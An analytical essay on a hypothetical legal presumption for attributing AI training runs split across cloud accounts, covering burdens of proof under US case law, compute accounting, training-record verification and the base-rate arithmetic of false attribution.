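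## A worked presumption and its rate of false attribution

The illustrative rule below would combine accounts held under different names, which the existing presumptions about AI models, chips and imported goods do not do. No government has proposed it, and its numbers are chosen to fit the Orlan example.

Suppose that a law requires a licence for any training run above 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. This is half the threshold in Executive Order 14110, and none of the three accounts reaches it alone. The authority may presume that two accounts served a single run if it first proves three facts:

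1. Common control: one party owns most of each account holder, or a reseller's records show that this party rented the chips on the dates in question.
2. Sustained exchange: for at least 30 days, the machines under the two accounts sent each other an average of 2 gigabytes a second or more. Traffic to a shared data store does not count.
3. Combined computing: together, the accounts performed more than 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, calculated from chip-hours and utilisation.

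To avoid the conjunction problem, the authority must show that all three facts are more likely than not to be true together. The traffic threshold is less than a tenth of what a trillion-parameter model would need if its chips exchanged 100,000 full updates in 100 days. A developer using newer methods that need less communication could stay below the threshold, and the authority would then have to prove its case without the presumption.

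The presumption is that the accounts were used for one training run and that all their computing counts towards its size. The authority still has to prove who controlled the accounts, and the presumption does not help it show which model the run produced.

Accounts 1 and 2 trigger the presumption if Pell's records show that Orlan rented the 10,000 chips. Orlan owns the subsidiary behind Account 1, the traffic between the accounts was heavy and regular, and the total is 0.76 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Account 3 does not trigger it. Pell paid the software company's invoices, but paying a bill does not count as common control under this rule, and the account exchanged almost no data with the other two.

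### Notice, deadlines and interim measures

The authority first orders the compute provider and Pell to preserve their records, then sends Orlan, the subsidiary and Pell a notice listing the accounts, the dates, the traffic measurements and the evidence of control. All three have 14 days to answer, and another 30 if they request an audit. The authority must decide within 30 days of receiving the full answer, or the presumption lapses, so official delay does not count against the customer the way it does against importers under the Xinjiang law.

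Meanwhile, the jobs keep running, but the customers cannot rent more chips and the provider limits how much data can leave the cluster. A trillion-parameter model takes up about 2 terabytes, so under a weekly limit well below that, a guilty customer could finish its training but would have trouble moving the model elsewhere before the decision. Innocent customers can keep working, although those that produce large files, such as film studios, would need an exemption.

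### Which burden moves to the customer

The drafters have to decide whether the customer must only produce evidence or must also convince the decision-maker. In US federal civil cases, the default rule is the U.S. Code's *Rule 301. Presumptions in Civil Cases Generally*, usually called Federal Rule of Evidence 301, which shifts only the burden of production. The burden of persuasion stays with the party that had it originally, unless a federal statute provides otherwise, as one does for Xinjiang goods.

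The federal rule does not specify how much evidence is enough. The Idaho Rules of Evidence, which shift the same burden, require enough for reasonable people to conclude that the presumed fact is untrue. If the party offers less, the court must treat the presumed fact as proved. North Dakota Courts' *Rule 301. Presumptions in a Civil Case Generally* (2014) sets a much higher standard, requiring the party to prove that the presumed fact is more probably false than true.

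Suppose Orlan answers that Accounts 1 and 2 ran separate experiments that happened to share intermediate results, and supplies job logs with different start dates and a statement from the engineer in charge. Under the Idaho version, that is probably enough to rebut the presumption. The authority then has to persuade the tribunal that there was one run, though it can still use the traffic as ordinary evidence. Under the North Dakota version, Orlan has to persuade the tribunal that there were two runs, and it loses if the evidence is evenly balanced.

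The presumption in this example shifts only the burden of production, and it uses Idaho's test for how much evidence meets that burden. Shifting the burden of persuasion would penalize the many honest customers who will have incomplete records. Under Idaho's test, a bare denial would not rebut the presumption, because it would not let a reasonable person conclude that the runs were separate. But a guilty developer with plausible logs could still rebut it, and the authority would then have to prove its case in full.

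### The connection between the proved and presumed facts

A US presumption must also be a reasonable inference from the facts proved. *Tot v. United States* (1943) concerned a law that barred people convicted of violent crimes from receiving guns shipped between states. The law let a jury presume, from possession alone, that such a person had received the gun from another state after the law took effect in July 1938. Frank Tot testified that he had bought his pistol in 1933 or 1934. The U.S. Supreme Court struck down the presumption because possessing a gun does not indicate where or when the owner got it.

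The government had argued that defendants knew better than anyone how they got their guns. The court replied that defendants know the facts best in nearly every criminal case, so the argument would let a legislature presume guilt from an indictment. Convenience can justify a presumption only if the inference is already reasonable, the accused has easier access to the proof, and having to answer causes no unfair hardship. An authority therefore cannot justify a presumption about cloud accounts just by pointing out that the customer has the code.

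*Leary v. United States* (1969) gave the test for criminal cases a rough numerical threshold. A court must be able to say "with substantial assurance" that the presumed fact is more likely than not to follow from the proved one. The Supreme Court rejected a presumption that anyone possessing marijuana knew it had been illegally imported. It studied seizure statistics and other evidence, some of it more recent than the law, because the facts behind a presumption can change. Similarly, heavy traffic between large clusters might be good evidence of joint training today but poor evidence in five years if other kinds of work come to need it.

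The *Leary* opinion also compares two earlier cases about illegal stills. The court had let juries infer from a man's presence at a still that he was helping to carry on the business, but not that he possessed or controlled the still. A similar distinction applies to accounts that exchange data. The traffic suggests that the accounts were used together, but it is much weaker evidence that Orlan controlled both, so the illustration requires separate proof of control.

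A year after *Leary*, in *Turner v. United States*, the U.S. Supreme Court upheld a presumption that heroin found in the country had been smuggled in. Virtually all heroin in the United States came from abroad, so the inference would almost always be right. Nobody has published a comparable figure for pairs of cloud accounts that meet the three conditions above, and a legislature would need one before attaching criminal penalties to the presumption.

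Civil rules face an easier test. The rule in *Usery v. Turner Elkhorn Mining Co.* (1976) presumed that a coal miner's black lung disease was caused by his work if he had worked in mines for ten years, and the mining company had to produce evidence to the contrary. The Supreme Court upheld the rule over the companies' objection that ten years in a clean mine is less dangerous than ten in a dusty one. It required only "some rational connection", and it accepted that old dust levels would be hard for a miner to prove.

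A civil presumption about accounts that meet fixed thresholds for traffic and computing would probably pass this test, since both have an obvious connection to joint training. But the test sets no minimum probability, so a presumption could pass it and still be wrong about most of the customers it covered.

The same case offers a model for handling unreliable tests. Congress had forbidden officials to reject a miner's claim solely because his X-ray was clear, though they could still consider the X-ray along with other evidence. In one study of about 200 miners whose X-rays showed no disease, autopsies found it in roughly a quarter. A law on computing could similarly forbid any finding that rests solely on workload-classification software.

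### What the provider, the reseller and the developer can each produce

| Party | Evidence it should have | What it usually cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Compute provider | Chip-hours, network traffic, interruptions, logins | The code, the data, or who a reseller's clients are |
| Pell | Its client list, and which client had which chips on which dates | What its clients ran |
| Orlan and its subsidiary | Job logs, code, saved copies of models, staff assignments | What other customers did on the same cluster |

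A presumption against the provider would fail the *Tot* conditions, because the provider may be unable to disprove what it cannot see. The illustration therefore requires the provider to hand over records but never to explain the work. This assumes the provider is independent of the developer. Heim and colleagues note that some leading AI developers run their own data centres or have exclusive partnerships with a provider, in which case an outside auditor should check the records.

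If Pell cannot say who used the chips of Account 2, the authority lacks proof of common control and the presumption does not arise. That would reward Pell for losing its records, so the law needs a separate duty to keep them. The penalty for breaching it would fall on Pell and not on its clients, who cannot make their reseller keep good records.

The provider's records can sometimes clear a customer. In conventional training, all the chips advance together, so if one machine fails, the whole run normally stops and restarts from the last saved copy. If Account 1 stopped for six hours while Account 2's chips stayed busy, the two accounts were probably running separate jobs. Several such interruptions over 100 days would be persuasive evidence, especially because Orlan could hardly have forged them.

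Orlan could also submit a compute account, a list of every job with its chip-hours, which must add up to the provider's bill. Accounts 1 and 2 used 52.8 million chip-hours. To bring the largest possible run below the licence threshold, Orlan does not have to explain all of them:

(0.76 − 0.50) ÷ 0.76 ≈ 34 per cent

It has to show that about 18 million chip-hours went to other work. If it has good records of failed experiments and of a chatbot that ran on some of the chips, it may be able to show this without revealing anything about its main project.

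An independent auditor can help when the evidence is too sensitive to give to the authority. The auditor would read the job logs and code in confidence and report only whether the accounts shared a run and how large it was. Neither Orlan nor the authority should be able to choose the auditor alone.

### Checking a training record

A developer that was training a smaller, lawful model can offer its training record. Developers routinely save copies of a model, called checkpoints, as it learns. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed that the chips also save occasional snapshots of the model's weights and compute a hash of each, a short code that changes if the data change. Inspectors would collect these hashes from a sample of chips and compare them with the developer's account of the training.

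The hashes connect the record to particular hardware. Without them, Orlan could submit a genuine record of a small run in another building. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimated in 2025 that this kind of logging was one to five years away, and Ansari still classed proof of training as a research problem in April 2026.

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) develops ways to test the record itself. The developer gives the verifier its data, code and checkpoints. The verifier picks a few stretches between checkpoints, repeats the training and compares the results. Because retraining takes a lot of compute, the verifier also applies a less demanding test to every stretch. This test relies on the paper's finding that a model temporarily does unusually well on the examples it has just learned from. If the developer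 claims to have used certain data between the fifth and sixth checkpoints, this effect should appear at the sixth checkpoint but not at the fifth.

The effect appeared in GPT-2 and in other language models with up to a billion parameters, and it was clearer in the larger ones. The checks can add as little as 1.3 per cent to the computing used in training. They also require the developer to fix the starting point and the order of the data in advance, because the developer could otherwise invent a false training history that ends in the right model. Choi and colleagues say that their methods are not provably secure, and that a forger who changes only a few examples will almost certainly escape detection.

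An honest developer can fail such a check because small variations in the hardware make a repeated stretch of training give a slightly different result. The verifier therefore has to set a tolerance loose enough to accept honest records but strict enough to reject forgeries. Repeating the whole run does not solve this problem. *SciCheck* (2026) points out that two runs with different random starting points end in different but equally valid models, whereas a few consecutive steps from a known starting point are nearly reproducible. *OVIG* (2026) compares gradients (the adjustments that training calculates at each step) and bases its tolerance on the variation that appears in ordinary use.

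The most practical recent system comes from Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*. Their software writes a signed entry for every update to the model, and each entry depends on the one before, so nobody can quietly alter the middle of the record. It also replays a random selection of updates. Suppose it replays each update with a probability of 1 per cent, always recognises a false one, and the developer cannot predict the selection. If 500 updates are false, the chance of missing them all is:

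0.99<sup>500</sup> ≈ 0.7 per cent

With 50 false updates, the chance is about 61 per cent. That may not matter much for a rule about size, because 50 of 100,000 updates use very little of the compute.

Liu and Sharma tested the system on models of 100 million to 2 billion parameters. Training the largest took up to 1.19 times as long. If that held for Account 3's 8,000 chips, a 100-day run would take 19 more days and cost about $7.3 million more at $2 per chip-hour. The system's security also depends on Liu and Sharma's stated assumption that the developer cannot forge the output of a small disguised program that signs the entries. They set out to solve the problem of researchers exaggerating results, and a government with full control of the machines would be a much harder opponent.

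They want to put the burden of proof on the trainer. This is reasonable for a scientist who chooses to publish a claim, but harsher for a company that did not expect an accusation. The software has to run during training, so a customer that did not install it cannot create the record afterwards. Until such records are standard practice, a tribunal should not treat a missing one as evidence of guilt.

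Even a perfect record proves only that a certain run took place, and Orlan has to show that no larger run did. It also needs the compute account to show how many chip-hours were left over. The two kinds of evidence also strengthen each other. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that if inspectors have accounted for the chips, a forger may have no more compute to fake a record than the declared job would have used.

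### How many of the accused would be innocent

A test's accuracy does not by itself show how many of the accounts it flags serve restricted runs. Suppose 10 of 10,000 large accounts serve restricted runs, and a test classifies both kinds of account correctly 95 per cent of the time. On average, it flags 9.5 of the 10 restricted accounts and 5 per cent of the other 9,990, or 499.5.

9.5 ÷ (9.5 + 499.5) ≈ 1.9 per cent

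About 98 of every 100 flagged accounts are therefore innocent, even though the test flags only 5 of every 100 innocent customers. An authority defending the test will quote the 5 per cent, but the 98 per cent is the relevant figure for a customer that has received a notice.

Adding tests greatly reduces the rate of false attribution if their errors are independent, meaning that an innocent customer who fails one test is no more likely than other innocent customers to fail the next.

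| Tests that must all flag the account | Restricted accounts flagged | Innocent accounts flagged | Share of flagged accounts that are restricted |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 9.5 | 499.5 | 1.9% |
| Two | 9.0 | 25.0 | 26.5% |
| Three | 8.6 | 1.2 | 87.3% |

Each positive result multiplies the odds that an account is restricted by 95 ÷ 5, or 19, so two multiply them by 361 and three by 6,859. The odds start at 1 to 999, so to reach the balance of probabilities the authority needs evidence about 1,000 times as likely from a restricted account as from an innocent one. Requiring three positive results misses about 1.4 of the 10 restricted accounts, compared with 0.5 when only one is required.

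Nobody knows how many restricted accounts there are. If there were 100 among the 10,000, about 16 per cent of the accounts flagged by one test would be restricted. The assumed 95 per cent detection rate is also generous for customers trying to hide. Ansari reports that nobody has systematically tested workload classification against deliberate evasion. If a test caught only half of the restricted accounts in the original example and still flagged 5 per cent of the innocent ones, the restricted share of flagged accounts would fall from 1.9 to 1 per cent.

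Looking for links between accounts makes the problem worse, because 10,000 accounts form about 50 million pairs. If an authority compared the traffic of every pair, and only one innocent pair in 100,000 looked suspicious, it would find about 500 false links. Most accounts are in different buildings and could not plausibly share a run, so the authority can exclude many pairs. Starting from known ownership and then comparing traffic also helps, since few pairs have a common owner.

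### Tests that repeat one another's mistakes

Real tests are rarely independent. Electricity use, chip activity and network traffic all reflect the same job, so a physics simulation that resembles training on one measure may resemble it on the others. Ownership and payment records may both depend on one false statement on an application form.

Suppose that each new test repeats the previous result for some accounts and gives an independent result for the rest. Each test on its own is still right 95 per cent of the time.

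| Tests that flagged the account | Fully independent | Repeats the last result for 10% of accounts | Repeats it for 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1.9% | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| Two | 26.5% | 11.1% | 3.4% |
| Three | 87.3% | 45.2% | 6.2% |

With an overlap of 10 per cent, an account that has failed three tests is more likely to be innocent than to have been used for a restricted run. At 50 per cent, the second and third tests add almost no evidence. An authority that multiplied the three results as if they were independent would claim 87 per cent confidence when the true figure was 6 per cent.

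In the illustration, the traffic and computing conditions overlap because large clusters tend to have plenty of both. Proof of common control comes from company registers and resellers' records, so its errors should be less correlated with errors about the workload. The authority could measure the overlap by running its tests on accounts whose work it already knows, including simulations and other jobs that look like training. Without that measurement, counting all the readings from one set of chips as a single test would be safer.

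### How the answers change the result

The customers' answers can correct some of these mistakes. Suppose that two independent tests flag 34 accounts, 9 restricted and 25 innocent, and that a law presumes all of them guilty. Fifteen of the innocent customers clear themselves with good records. The other 10 have a few logs and a witness, which is enough to meet the burden of production but not to convince anyone. One restricted customer is cleared by a convincing forgery.

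If the law shifts the burden of persuasion, the authority wins against 8 restricted and 10 innocent customers, so more than half of its findings are false attributions. If the law shifts only the burden of production, the authority must still prove its case against those 10, and it should fail if the two tests are its only evidence. But if 4 of the 8 restricted customers can also produce a few logs and a witness, it should fail against them too, leaving 4 correct findings and no false ones.

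Which result is better depends on the consequences of a finding. Catching 4 more restricted runs may justify 10 false findings if each only requires the customer to file an unnecessary report, but not if each puts a customer out of business.

### Matching the action to the evidence

The authority can take small, reversible steps against an account on weak evidence and wait for strong evidence before doing anything that would seriously harm its owner.

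| Evidence | Chance that the account is restricted, in the example | Proportionate action |
|---|---|---|
| One test | About 2% | The provider keeps its records and runs a different kind of test |
| Two independent tests | About 27% | A confidential request for an explanation and basic records |
| Three independent tests | About 87% | Formal notice, limits on new chips and outgoing data, an audit |
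| The above, and no adequate answer | Depends on how many innocent customers cannot answer | A licence requirement or a modest civil fine |
| Logs, checkpoints or witnesses that identify the run and its controller | High, if the evidence is genuine | A large fine or loss of access |

These percentages apply only to the example. If the tests are correlated, three positive results might justify only a request for an explanation. The authority should therefore base its action on the measured share of similar accounts found to have hosted restricted runs, and update that share as cases close. It would also need to investigate some unflagged accounts to learn how many restricted runs it was missing.

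A customer's failure to answer a formal notice after 44 days is more serious than failure to answer a first request, which may have gone to somebody who had left the company. Even so, a small firm may simply lack the money for an audit. The authority could pay for audits of small customers and recover the cost from those it finds to have broken the law. At $100,000 each, auditing all 25 innocent accounts in the two-test example would cost $2.5 million, far less than the $11.5 million that the software company behind Account 3 would lose from one 30-day suspension.

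Criminal punishment would usually also need evidence of what the defendant knew or intended, which traffic measurements cannot supply. The authority should keep a customer's name confidential until it has made a finding, because a public notice can do harm before it is withdrawn. Xiaomi's partners and investors began to leave within weeks of a listing that the government later dropped.
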